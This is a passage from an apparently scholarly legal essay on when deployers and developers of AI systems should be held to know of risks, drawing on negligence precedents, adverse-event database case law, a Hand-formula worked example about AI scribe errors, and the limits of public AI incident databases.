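Unlike asbestos companies, AI developers can excuse an error by saying that no amount of reading or testing would have revealed it in advance, because they often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. Abungu thinks developers should not benefit from opacity that they chose, and calls the design decisions behind it "abstraction choices".

Abungu's proposal covers personal injuries caused by highly autonomous AI agents, which carry out tasks with little or no human supervision. In one of the article's examples, an agent that schedules a hospital's operating rooms wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer would want the risk described narrowly. Where judges consider foreseeability in deciding duty, Abungu wants them to ask more broadly whether such agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse.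 The answer would nearly always be yes. Juries would still examine the details when deciding breach and proximate cause. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, would also define the risk broadly, but at the proximate cause stage.

But ordinary negligence law can already deal with a bad design choice. If a more transparent system would have done the job nearly as well and injured fewer people, a jury can find that choosing the opaque one was careless. If no transparent system could have done the job, the developer gave up nothing that would have protected the patient, and it is hard to see why opacity should count against the developer. Either way, the plaintiff gains little from a special rule about foreseeability.

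Part of the proposal survives this objection. In states where the judge considers foreseeability before recognising a duty, a plaintiff may lose before a jury hears anything about the design. Abungu's rule would let that plaintiff continue, but the plaintiff would still need test results or incident reports to show that the developer should have known about a particular fault. The argument is also weaker against a deployer such as the hospital, which chose to use an opaque system but did not design it.

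### Professionals judged by their colleagues

On 13 October 1947, two men had minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield, and the spinal anaesthetic left both paralysed from the waist down. The anaesthetic came in glass ampoules, which the hospital kept in phenol, a disinfectant. Phenol had seeped into two of the ampoules through cracks too fine to see. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales held in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) that the anaesthetist, Dr Graham, had not been negligent. He had inspected both ampoules, and competent anaesthetists in 1947 did not know that invisible cracks could let phenol in.

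A textbook first warned British anaesthetists of the danger in 1951. Lord Justice Denning wrote that the court must not look at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". But he added that a hospital that continued the practice after the textbook's warning could not complain if a court found it negligent. A published warning could therefore make it negligent to continue a practice that had not been negligent in 1947.

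Graham needed only to ask a nurse to add a strong dye to the phenol, which would have revealed any leak. The cost of this precaution (B in the Hand formula) was close to zero, but so was the probability of harm that a competent anaesthetist would have estimated. Some hospitals already used dye, and American publications had mentioned it, but the judges did not expect Graham to have read them. Under *Borel*, a manufacturer would have struggled to explain why it had missed them. A professional who uses a product has to know what competent colleagues know, which may lag well behind the published literature.

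So it matters where a warning is published. Anaesthetists read anaesthesia textbooks, so every competent anaesthetist soon knows about a warning in one. Pharmacists do not usually read AI incident databases. A notice from a pharmacy regulator about chatbots and drug interactions would be much more like the 1951 textbook than three database entries are, even if it only repeated information from the database.

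### Employers who knew more than average

The most detailed English rules on keeping up with new knowledge come from cases about workplace disease. In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), a worker died of cancer after years of contact with mineral oil, a danger the company's doctor knew about. Mr Justice Swanwick said that an employer can generally follow a recognised practice that has caused no trouble, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it is clearly bad. Where knowledge is developing, the employer must "keep reasonably abreast of it and not be too slow to apply it". An employer that knows more than average about a risk may have to take more than the usual precautions.

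A later case about deafness in shipyards shows how one publication can fix the date from which a whole industry should have known. In *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers*, reported in 1984, Mr Justice Mustill chose 1963 because the Ministry of Labour published a booklet called *Noise and the Worker* that year. After that, he wrote, "there was no excuse for ignorance". According to the Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit*, liability for noise of 90 decibels or more still generally runs from 1963. Mustill also said that employers may have to look for facts that are not obvious, but that courts should be slow to blame an employer for not "ploughing a lone furrow".

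Liability for quieter noise was harder to decide. The claimant in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited*, decided by the UK Supreme Court in 2011, started work in a knitting factory in 1971. Eighteen years of noise at about 85 decibels slightly damaged her hearing. A government code of practice from 1972 set a limit of 90 decibels but warned that this would not remove all risk, so employers could foresee that noise below the limit would harm some workers. The judges disagreed by more than a decade about when it stopped being reasonable for employers to rely on the code.

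| Earliest liability in negligence for noise of 85 to 90 decibels | Average employers | Courtaulds and Pretty Polly |
|---|---|---|
| Trial judge and Supreme Court majority | 1 January 1990 | Start of 1985 |
| Court of Appeal | January 1988 | Late 1983 |
| Dissenting Supreme Court justices | Late 1970s | Late 1970s |

The trial judge held that average employers could rely on the code until the late 1980s, when a government consultation made the terms of a new European directive generally known. He then allowed them two years to act. Courtaulds and Pretty Polly had understood the risk by the beginning of 1983, so their two years ended earlier. A Pretty Polly memorandum from December 1982 put the risk of hearing damage at 10% after forty years of exposure to 85 decibels. Courtaulds had opposed an earlier European proposal because of the cost, without denying that such noise was harmful.

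These companies were worse off because they had looked into the problem. The trial judge admitted this was unattractive. Lord Mance, who wrote the lead judgment, thought it was wrong because their figures came from published material. He would have accepted an earlier date if their diligence had produced new facts, but they had only formed a stricter view of known facts. Two other justices in the majority disagreed with him on this point, and the earlier date stood.

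Mance's distinction would work well for AI. If the pharmacy chain finds a dozen dangerous answers in its own logs, it has new facts and should act on them sooner than its competitors. If its staff only read a public database and worry about it, they know nothing its competitors could not have read. Under the rule the UK Supreme Court applied, however, a memorandum summarising the database might be enough to bring forward the date from which the chain must act. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise the chain not to write one, which would be bad for its customers.

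Guy Warwick, the smallest employer in the case, never had more than 400 workers, and there was no evidence that anyone there had heard of the 1972 code. The trial judge gave it the same date as other average employers. Its ignorance did not help it, but it was not expected to know more than other employers could learn from the official guidance. Quantum, the company responsible for Mrs Baker's factory, also kept the later date even though one of its managers had known about the earlier European proposal, because knowing that a risk is being debated is different from understanding it.

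The two years allowed to act would be far too long for most chatbots. A knitting company had to measure noise in its factories, buy ear protectors and persuade people to wear them. The pharmacy chain would need only an afternoon to stop its chatbot answering questions about drug combinations. Even in *Baker*, Mance would have given Courtaulds only nine months if his view had prevailed, because it had already surveyed its factories.

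### When a whole industry is behind

The pharmacy chain's best argument is still that no pharmacy it knows of reads AI incident databases. The majority in *Baker* gave great weight to common practice, but that practice followed an official limit. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, the two dissenting justices thought even following that limit was not enough, because ear protection could have reduced a known risk without excessive cost. An industry with no official guidance to follow is in a weaker position.

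The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. A government station had been broadcasting weather forecasts twice a day, but neither tug had a working radio. Other tugs heard the forecast and took shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios, so the owners of these two could say they had followed their trade's normal practice. Judge Learned Hand still held them liable, because a suitable radio was cheap and a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

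This case is the customer's best authority for arguing that the chain should have searched for AI incidents. The tug owners were at fault because they had no way to hear a warning that someone else was already giving for free, and a company that never searches for AI incidents is in much the same position. But the forecasts covered the weather on the captains' own route that night, whereas an AI incident database contains thousands of reports on subjects ranging from self-driving cars to faked photographs. The closer a database comes to sending pharmacies a short list of failures in pharmacy chatbots, the harder it will be for them to justify ignoring it.

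### Which deployers need an expert's knowledge

Under these cases, a small shop that rents a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries and returns would not need an expert's knowledge. A court would expect it, like Guy Warwick, to know official guidance and widely publicised failures, whether or not the owner had read about them. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, the shop would also have to take inexpensive and obvious precautions, such as switching the chatbot off when customers complain that it is giving dangerous advice.

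Under *Roe*, a law firm has to know what competent lawyers know. That now includes the fact that chatbots sometimes invent court cases, which lawyers have learned from colleagues' public embarrassments. It probably does not include technical research on how often a document-review tool overlooks a clause, at least until a bar association or the legal press warns about it. A large firm with its own AI team could be held to a higher standard under *Stokes*, because the team may know much more than an average firm.

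A hospital is expected to read more, because its doctors must keep up with their own specialties. If a medical journal reports that a widely used diagnostic tool misses sepsis, the report should reach them even if an entry in a general AI database would not. Denning held that a hospital is responsible for its whole staff, including visiting anaesthetists, so it could not avoid liability by blaming the doctor who used the tool. Many large hospitals employ people to evaluate software, which makes it easier to show that those hospitals had greater than average knowledge.

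A hospital that trains its own diagnostic tool is also a developer. American courts would have good reason to hold it to the standard in *Borel*, although Wisdom was writing about companies that sell their products. The hospital would then have to follow the technical literature and test the tool on its own patients' records before relying on it.

The pharmacy chain is an expert on medicines but not on language models. A court following *Roe* would expect it to know that the painkiller and the blood thinner were dangerous together, but might not expect it to know about three failures at other retailers. However, the chain also wrote the chatbot's instructions and chose its product pages, so it is effectively the manufacturer of that part of the system. Wisdom's duty to test suits the chain better than his duty to read. If a pharmacist had asked the chatbot about common drug combinations before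 the launch, the chain might well have found the error without reading any incident reports.

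## How courts use official databases of complaints and adverse events

The FDA collects reports of adverse events in two databases, FAERS for drugs and MAUDE for medical devices. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, publishes drivers' complaints about their cars. People suing manufacturers often cite reports in these databases to show that a company knew about a problem. Their cases are the closest precedent for using AI incident reports the same way.

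### Notice without proof of cause

A report in one of these databases is usually weak evidence that a product hurt anyone, because the person who wrote it may have been wrong about the cause and is not in court to answer questions. American courts generally exclude such reports as hearsay if a party offers them to prove that what they say is true. The hearsay rule does not exclude them if the party offers them only to show that somebody received a warning. If a tenant tells a landlord that the stairs are rotten, the landlord has a reason to check the stairs, whether or not the tenant is right.

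The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit applied this reasoning to drug reports in *Benedi v. McNeil-P.P.C.* (1995). Antonio Benedi, who regularly drank wine with dinner, took Tylenol for flu and later needed a liver transplant. The court held that the jury could consider reports of liver damage in other people who had combined the drug with alcohol, as evidence that the maker had notice of the danger. Jurors may treat forty reports as proof of forty injuries, so a judge can tell them to use the reports only on the question of notice, or exclude the reports if the risk of confusion is too great.

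*Benedi* also addressed substantial similarity, the requirement that earlier incidents be enough like the one in dispute to be relevant. A plaintiff who uses earlier incidents to prove a defect has to show that they probably had the same cause, but one who uses them to prove notice only has to show that they were similar enough to alert the company to the danger. The Fifth Circuit had relaxed the requirement in the same way in *Jackson v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co.* (1986), a case about a truck wheel that came apart explosively.

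This would help the pharmacy chain's customer a good deal. If one of the three reports concerned a chatbot that ran on a different language model, it would prove almost nothing about whether the chain's own chatbot was defective. But a careful pharmacy could still have learned from it that chatbots make this kind of mistake, and that it should test its own.

An FDA regulation, 21 CFR 803.16, draws a similar line for medical devices. A company or hospital that sends in a device report does not necessarily admit that the device, or anyone on its staff, caused the injury, and it may deny this later. The FDA wants reports before anyone is sure of the cause, and few companies would send them if each one amounted to a confession. But the regulation is about cause. A patient can still argue that a manufacturer that reported a broken pump in March knew in March that its pumps might break. (Some other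 laws keep certain reports out of court altogether.)

### Twenty amputations

On 7 April 2000, Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic in Vermont with a migraine. A physician assistant gave her Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug, by "IV-push", which means injecting it directly into a vein. The drug got into an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her right hand and then her forearm. Wyeth, the manufacturer, had warned on the label of gangrene if the drug entered an artery, but had not specifically warned about IV-push. Clinicians could almost eliminate the risk by dripping the drug from a hanging bag of saline, because saline does not flow properly unless the catheter is in a vein.

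Levine presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations after Phenergan injections. Wyeth had learned of the first in 1967, told the FDA about it and worked with the agency to change the label. The jury found Wyeth negligent and awarded Levine $7.4 million, which the trial judge reduced to account for her earlier settlement with the clinic. Before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), Wyeth no longer disputed that the label had caused the injury, but argued that she could not sue because the FDA had approved it. Six of the nine justices rejected that argument.

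Wyeth argued in part that FDA rules let it strengthen a warning without prior approval only if it had new information. Justice Stevens replied that a new analysis of old reports can count as new information, because evidence of a risk accumulates and the same data may mean something different later. As the amputations continued, Wyeth could have analysed them together and added a stronger warning. A manufacturer that responds well to early reports can therefore still be at fault for how it responds as more arrive.

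Twenty amputations since the 1960s is a small number for a drug that the FDA first approved in injectable form in 1955. Stevens did not ask how many injections had gone well. The Hand formula suggests why a low rate would not have helped Wyeth much, because losing an arm is a very large loss and adding a sentence telling clinicians to use a drip is almost no burden. The cause was also unusually clear, since gangrene in an arm that has just had an injection, unlike a headache, has very few possible causes.

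Levine's lawyers also used evidence about another company's product. Pfizer had withdrawn Vistaril, a different anti-nausea drug, from intravenous use decades earlier because it had caused gangrene and amputations. Stevens mentioned this only in a footnote, so it is hard to know how much the evidence mattered, but it is the same sort as a report about another retailer's chatbot.

### Source, content and context

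Two years later, in *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court considered how strong such reports have to be. Investors accused Matrixx, the seller of a cold remedy called Zicam, of hiding reports that some users had lost their sense of smell. Matrixx argued that the reports did not matter to investors because they were not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily explain them.

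The justices rejected that test. According to *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Test for Materiality*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, they reasoned that doctors and regulators act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, so reasonable investors sometimes would too. Statistical significance was still relevant, but it did not decide every case.

The justices also refused to treat every report as important. The FDA entered nearly 500,000 reports of adverse events into its system in 2009, as the National Law Review notes in its extracts from the opinion, and people who take a drug often fall ill for unrelated reasons. The investors therefore needed more than the existence of reports. The source, content or context of the reports could be enough. The investors met this requirement because medical experts and researchers had given Matrixx information that plausibly linked Zicam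 to the loss of smell, according to another article in the National Law Review.

*Matrixx* is about what a company must tell its investors, so it does not define notice in negligence, but its approach still suits AI incident reports. A hospital pharmacist who describes a chatbot's error and attaches the conversation gives a deployer much more information than an anonymous complaint that "the bot is dangerous". The pharmacist's report is also better than most drug reports in one respect, because anyone who knows the two medicines can see that the chatbot's answer was wrong. It is still uncertain whether the answer led to the bleeding.

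### What complaints show about a company's knowledge

Courts have looked most closely at complaint counts in consumer fraud cases, where buyers say that a company hid a defect in a product it sold them. The buyers must show that the company knew of the defect at the time of sale. In a negligence case, it can be enough that the company should have known, so complaints too weak for a fraud claim may still help an injured person. Most of the fraud rulings come early in a case, when the judge assumes that the buyers' allegations are true and decides only whether they make a plausible claim.

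*Wilson v. Hewlett-Packard* (2012), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, shows how such a claim fails. Two people bought HP laptops in 2004. One laptop stopped taking power two years later, and the other gave off smoke, sparks and flames in 2008. The buyers submitted fourteen complaints from other customers, some of whom described fires. Twelve complaints were undated, and the other two were made more than two years after the buyers' purchases. The buyers also did not explain where or how the customers had complained. The court concluded that the complaints did not suggest HP knew of the defect when it sold the laptops. An earlier lawsuit over other HP models did not suggest this either, because the buyers never alleged that those computers had overheated.

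The Ninth Circuit reached a different result on this point in *Williams v. Yamaha Motor Corp* (2017). Boat owners alleged that a design defect made the exhausts of Yamaha's outboard motors corrode after 500 to 700 hours of use, when a motor should last at least 2,000. Individual supervisors at Yamaha had each handled as many as 40 or 50 complaints about the corrosion, beginning in 2001. The company had set up a separate department in Georgia, with about two dozen staff, to deal with the complaints. Staff recorded them in an internal database, and a named manager reviewed them.

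Yamaha argued that no one could have complained in 2001, because a typical owner runs a motor for only 100 hours a year and would not have noticed the corrosion for at least five years. The owners answered that heavy users had reached 500 hours much sooner, and Smith accepted this. Something similar should happen with chatbots. A retailer whose chatbot answers 10,000 questions a day will see a rare mistake long before a small chain does, and the small chain can learn of it from the retailer's incident reports before it has any incidents of its own.

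Smith conceded that "40 or 50" complaints mean little without some context. He did not know how many motors Yamaha had sold or how many complaints it normally received. But Yamaha had created a whole department in response, which suggested that Yamaha itself thought the number was unusual. This is a clever way around missing exposure figures, though it works only if the company reacted. (The owners lost anyway. They had not shown an unreasonable safety hazard, since all outboard motors corrode eventually and they had not alleged that anyone had suffered a fire.)

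Yamaha had received many more complaints than the fourteen in *Wilson*, and they had started early enough, but the route they took probably mattered most. The boat owners could trace the complaints from customers to a supervisor, into a database and on to a manager. Smith contrasted this with cases in which customers had posted complaints on websites unconnected to the company. On that reasoning, the pharmacy chain would be at serious legal risk if customers had complained about the chatbot to its own helpline and a manager had read the log. The three reports in a public database look much more like the complaints posted on unconnected websites.

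### Complaints to the road safety regulator

Complaints in a public database can still be evidence of what a company knew if the company reads them. In *Cirulli v. Hyundai* (2009), a trial judge allowed a claim that Hyundai had known its Sonata cars were corroding dangerously. The plaintiff alleged that the company had constantly tracked NHTSA's database since 1999 and had seen an unusual number of reports. In the HP case, the Ninth Circuit cited this allegation as an example of a stronger claim.

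Judges are more sceptical when plaintiffs have only the complaints. In *Kerr v. General Motors LLC* (2025), before the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, buyers alleged that fuel pumps in Chevrolet and GMC vehicles made them stall. They attached a sample of 34 complaints to NHTSA, only two of them from before 2023. Judge Andrews thought the complaints alone were "highly unlikely" to have put GM on notice, because GM would have sold hundreds of thousands of vehicles over about four years.

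Andrews let the buyers' main consumer protection claims continue because GM had sent out service bulletins about fuel pump problems and, in February 2023, had recalled 23,614 vehicles after identifying 710 stalls over 18 months. If all of those stalls involved the recalled vehicles, that is about three for every hundred vehicles, which is hard to explain by chance. One couple had bought their car four months before the recall, when GM could plausibly have already known about the defect. The recall did not cover the buyers' own vehicles, but Andrews accepted that recalling other vehicles with the same defective part can suggest that a manufacturer knew of the defect. That reasoning would help a plaintiff whose evidence comes from other deployers of the same AI model.

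Andrews also quoted an earlier ruling that a company cannot be certain of a systemic fault after about 100 failures in a national market over several years. That is true, but negligence does not require certainty, and 100 failures may be a good reason to investigate.

Four months later, Jennifer Hall, another judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, allowed buyers to continue with a claim about defective engine parts in *Snowman v. FCA US LLC* (2025). She considered service bulletins, consumer complaints and posts on online forums together. Public complaints seem to work best when they confirm what the company's own documents already suggest.

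To show that a seller knew of a defect, complaints also have to predate the sale. In the Ninth Circuit's *Andre Wong v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc* (2024), most complaints about the air conditioning in Honda Civics came after the buyers had bought their cars, and the judges thought the rest were too few. Honda had told dealers in mid-2017 that it was investigating a problem in certain Civics, but the judges held that the early stages of investigating what might be an isolated fault do not amount to knowledge. This ruling is more lenient toward companies that investigate a problem than the English ruling on Courtaulds and Pretty Polly was. But if the case had been a negligence claim about brake failure, a company that had begun to investigate would have had reason to warn drivers before it was sure of the fault.

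In *Lessin v. Ford Motor Company* (2026), the Ninth Circuit applied the same logic to successive versions of a product. Owners of Ford pickups complained that the steering shook, and a trial judge grouped buyers of the 2005–2007 and 2017–2019 designs together for their fraud claims. The appeal judges held that evidence from the years in between could show what Ford knew when it sold the later trucks, but not the earlier ones. They also told the trial judge to consider whether the shake was more common in some designs than in others. The ruling is not binding precedent, but a court would need to make similar distinctions between versions of an AI model.

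The pharmacy's customer has an advantage over a car buyer on timing. A fraud claim over a car depends on what the maker knew when it sold the car. The pharmacy chain supplies a new answer to each question, so it can take account of any report that appeared before the customer asked hers, even if the chatbot had already been running for a year. The chain's position is closer to that of Wyeth, which the Supreme Court held responsible for keeping its warnings adequate for as long as the drug was on sale.

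### When a company fails to report

All of this assumes someone filed the reports. Patients have sued device makers for not filing them, partly because federal law blocks many other state claims about devices that went through the FDA's full approval process. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), a man became paraplegic after problems with an implanted pump that delivered pain medicine to his spine. He alleged that Medtronic knew of the risk and failed to report it to the FDA. The Ninth Circuit allowed the claim because it read Arizona law as letting a manufacturer meet its duty to warn by telling a third party such as the FDA.

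Arizona's Supreme Court disagreed in *Conklin v. Medtronic* (2018), a case about an insulin pump. It held that Arizona law requires a manufacturer to warn patients, or doctors who can be expected to pass the warning on. Because the FDA does not have to publish the reports it receives, a report to the FDA is not a warning to the patient. The ruling settled the question under Arizona law, but courts applying other states' laws still disagree.

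Applied to AI, *Conklin* would make it harder to sue a developer for keeping failures out of an incident database. It would also help a deployer that had not searched one. A court that doubts that doctors see reports in a government database should be slow to assume that pharmacists see reports in a voluntary AI database.

### Makers and users

The defendants in all these cases had made or sold the product, and the reports were mostly about that product. Drug makers, like AI developers, receive complaints that their customers never see. FDA rules also require a drug maker, but not a hospital that buys the drug, to revise the label as soon as reasonable evidence links the drug to a serious hazard.

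Levine's case nearly tested what a user should know, but her claims against the clinic and the clinician settled, so the courts never had to decide whether a clinic should have known about the 20 amputations. The clinic would hardly have needed a database to learn of the danger, because Wyeth's label described reports of gangrene that required amputation. There was also evidence that the physician assistant had exceeded the dose on the label and kept injecting after Levine complained of pain. A jury could have found the clinic careless just for ignoring the label.

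Drug manufacturers normally collect reports about their drugs and turn them into warnings for doctors to read. An AI developer can do the same for its customers. If the developer had told the pharmacy chain in its documentation that the model gave unreliable answers about drug combinations, the chain's customer would have a far better case than she has with three reports that nobody at the chain had read.

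If the developer said nothing, the customer would have to argue that the chain should have looked for incident reports itself. *The T.J. Hooper* supports her, but judges in the complaint cases have hesitated to assume that even a manufacturer knew about complaints on outside websites, and a user has less reason to look for them. The chain could also argue that official databases have well-known gaps and errors, and that AI incident databases rely largely on the press.

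If the chain had signed up for alerts about chatbot failures, however, she could argue that it had actual notice, as with Hyundai's alleged tracking of the NHTSA database. The chain would then have to explain what it did with the alerts.

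## What a set of AI incident reports can show about risk

In the Yamaha case, the Ninth Circuit could not tell whether 40 or 50 complaints were a lot, because it did not know how many outboard motors the company had sold. A deployer that finds two or three reports about an AI system has the same problem. A worked example helps show how much a few reports can prove and what else the deployer would need to know.

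The example uses the Hand formula, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the losses it would prevent on average. Judge Hand set it out in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. He put no figures on the cost of the precaution, the probability of an accident or the size of the loss.

### Two reports about an AI scribe

Suppose a group of clinics uses an AI scribe, a program that listens to appointments and writes the doctor's notes. The scribe sometimes writes down the wrong dose of a medicine. Someone usually notices, but occasionally the error seriously injures a patient, at an average cost of $500,000. The clinics hold 100,000 appointments a year. For $300,000 a year, they could pay nurses to check every dose against the recording, which would prevent all such injuries.

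The clinics' manager does not know how often the scribe causes serious harm. For simplicity, suppose that only two rates are possible, 0.1 or 2 injuries per 100,000 appointments. Based on the supplier's tests and experience with other software, the manager thinks there is a 10% chance that the higher rate is correct. The clinics would lose an average of $50,000 a year at the lower rate and $1 million at the higher rate. Weighting these losses by their chances gives 0.9 × $50,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $145,000. That is less than $300,000, so the clinics may skip the check.

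The manager then searches an incident database. Other clinics have used the same scribe in a million appointments, and one injury in ten ends up in the database. At the lower rate, a million appointments would cause one injury, so the database would hold 0.1 reports on average. At the higher rate they would cause 20 injuries and the database would hold two reports on average. The actual number depends partly on luck. For rare events that happen independently of each other, the Poisson formula gives the probability of finding exactly k reports when the average is λ:

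P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

The manager multiplies these probabilities by the original 10% chance of the higher rate and 90% chance of the lower rate. For one report, this gives 0.1 × 27.1% = 2.7% for the higher rate and 0.9 × 9.0% = 8.1% for the lower rate. The chance of the higher rate is then 2.7 / (2.7 + 8.1), or 25%.

| Reports found | Probability at the lower rate | Probability at the higher rate | Chance that the higher rate is true | Expected yearly loss |
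|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 13.5% | 1.6% | $66,000 |
| 1 | 9.0% | 27.1% | 25% | $287,000 |
| 2 | 0.45% | 27.1% | 87% | $876,000 |
| 3 | 0.015% | 18.0% | 99% | $993,000 |

After one report the expected loss is still slightly below the cost of the nurses. A second report raises it above that cost, so the check becomes due. Each report has such a large effect because it multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 20, the ratio of the higher rate to the lower one.

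The result for a single report depends on small differences in the manager's starting estimate. A manager who started at 11% instead of 10% would have had to hire the nurses after the first report, and no court could say which starting point was reasonable. Two reports are much stronger evidence, since even a manager who started at 1% would have had to act on them. Real injury rates could take any value, not just one of two, which would make these results less clear-cut without changing their direction.

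On the same figures, a search is worth about $40,000 a year, averaged over everything it might turn up. The manager has about a 6% chance of finding two or more reports. In more than nine out of ten of those cases, the higher rate is the true one, and the clinics avoid $1 million in injuries by spending $300,000. By Hand's test, the clinics should therefore run the search if it costs less than about $40,000 a year, which it surely does. This is a good answer to the pharmacy chain's argument that nobody in its trade reads incident databases, but only if the chain could have understood what it found.

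### The same two reports with more users

If other clinics had used the scribe in ten million appointments instead of one million, the database would hold an average of one report at the lower rate and 20 at the higher rate. Two reports would be ordinary at the lower rate, but the chance of finding so few at the higher rate is about 4 in 10 million. The manager can practically rule out the higher rate, so the two reports now lower the expected loss from the initial $145,000 to $50,000. Due care would require the nurses' check only if there were at least seven reports.

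Suppose instead that the figure of one million was right, but the two reports are different newspapers' accounts of the same patient's injury. The clinics then have evidence of one injury, and the expected loss is $287,000, not $876,000. A jury that missed the duplication would find the clinics careless for skipping a precaution they had no duty to take.

To estimate the rate of injury from a count of reports, a deployer needs to know how often others have used the system, what share of injuries reach the database, whether the reports describe separate injuries, and whether the system caused them. For most AI systems, the public databases provide little of this information.

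### How many incidents the databases hold

In mid-November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,000 entries. That total includes hazards, events that might lead to harm but have not yet done so. The entries dated 12 November include a new Israeli cruise missile, India's funding of a satellite network and a speech about jobs by a governor of the US Federal Reserve. That spring, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards among the monitor's entries.

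The AI Incident Database is much smaller, with 1,460 incidents at about the same time, because volunteers send in articles and human editors decide what to accept. It added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). By 21 September the newest entry on its home page was number 1697, about a police officer in California who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing and her other partners. In that case the technology worked as intended. In number 1695, which is closer to the clinics' problem, an AI scribe in Australia falsely wrote in a patient's medical record that she used psychedelic mushrooms.

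Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) make the most careful attempt to count reported incidents in *Whose Risks Count?*. They took every entry from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, dropped OECD entries in which no harm had occurred, and merged records of the same event. Language models did most of the classifying, and their labels closely matched a human coder's on a sample of 100 incidents. The final set contains 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor alone. General-purpose AI systems have reached billions of users, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, so 9,001 incidents in more than ten years can only be a small fraction of the harm.

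### How an incident fails to reach a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident must pass through before it appears in a public database. If a patient takes twice the right dose because of the scribe's error, somebody has to notice the harm and then trace it to the scribe rather than to a slip by the doctor. A record of the error has to survive, which it will not if the clinics delete their recordings after a week. Somebody who has seen the record has to report it. The database's contributors or software then have to pick up the report, and it has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

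Losses compound across these stages. If 70% of harms passed each stage, about 12% would reach the database, close to the one in ten in the worked example. If only half passed each stage, fewer than 2% would. For most AI systems, nobody knows which figure is closer to the true rate.

The share of injuries reported matters as much as the number of uses, because the calculation depends only on the product of the two. If the database received reports of only one injury in a hundred, a single report from a million appointments would raise the chance of the higher rate to 65% and the expected loss to $665,000, and the nurses' check would be required immediately. Heavy under-reporting makes each report count for more, so a defendant who dismisses an incident database as incomplete unintentionally makes its few reports look worse.

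Many incidents are lost even at the first stage. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services that run generative AI, in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A company that relied on its monitors alone would have missed these or found them later. The paper also notes that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, so a wrong dose that a pharmacist catches will usually leave no public record.

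Companies' own disclosures do little to fill the gap. Firms listed in the US must describe their important risks to investors, and Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had built or deployed the AI systems involved. They could match 1,901 incidents to filings from both before and after the event. In half of these, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) themselves. They had warned of the risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they supplied the system, but in 24% where they only used it.

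Since 2023, editors of the AI Incident Database have tagged reports in which a developer or deployer officially responds to an incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined all 163 reports with this tag and found that 97% did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Many recorded statements by victims, campaigners or politicians. In the few genuine responses, companies promised to learn from the failure but gave no details of what they would change.

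### What the press notices

Because the databases depend on the press, they reflect what journalists find interesting. In March 2025, Richards and colleagues downloaded the AI Incident Database, which then held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, almost all in English. Sixteen large technology companies had built or deployed the system in 35% of the incidents. That share partly reflects how many people use their products and how readily newspapers write about them.

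A few volunteers also strongly influence the contents. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents about ShotSpotter, a system that police use to locate gunfire from sound recordings, and suspected that a small team of editors was particularly interested in police technology. They also warn against treating the number of articles attached to an incident, which ranged from 1 to 58, as a measure of its importance. One prolific contributor told them that the search for more articles ended when new ones added nothing or time ran out.

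In a 2026 roundup for the AI Incident Database, the editors acknowledged that deepfake scams feature heavily among new entries because they feature heavily in the news. They also stressed that reporting in other languages matters, because scammers who reuse a method abroad adapt it to whatever local people trust.

Gradual harm is the least likely to make the news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that its sources favour sudden and alarming events that attract legal attention. A child who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot may never produce an event to report. For the same reason, an incident database would be a poor guide for a deployer whose main risk is a small, steady bias in credit decisions.

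Press attention also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, describes two opposite effects. As public interest in AI grows, the press reports more of its failures, even if they are no more common. But as AI becomes routine, ordinary failures stop being news. The paper presents the second effect as probably much larger, though this is a judgement and not a measurement. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) partly avoids the problem by tracking the share of coverage that falls under each of 14 themes. These shares are useful for seeing where press attention is moving, but they don't show where the danger is.

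In the worked example, suppose a scandal about AI scribes sends journalists looking for more cases, so that four injuries in ten reach the database instead of one. Two reports from a million appointments would then mean only a 2% chance that the higher rate is the true one, and an expected loss of about $71,000. A manager who did not know about the extra attention would put the loss at $876,000.

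### Repeated failures and uncertain causes

The calculation also assumes that each report stands for one injury, but Sidhu and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. The AI Incident Database's editors have a practical reason to group such failures, since each new incident takes them time. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed filing repeated failures as "variants" of the first if they involve the same system, the same causes and similar harm. One of their examples is a facial recognition system at a checkpoint that misidentifies one person after another.

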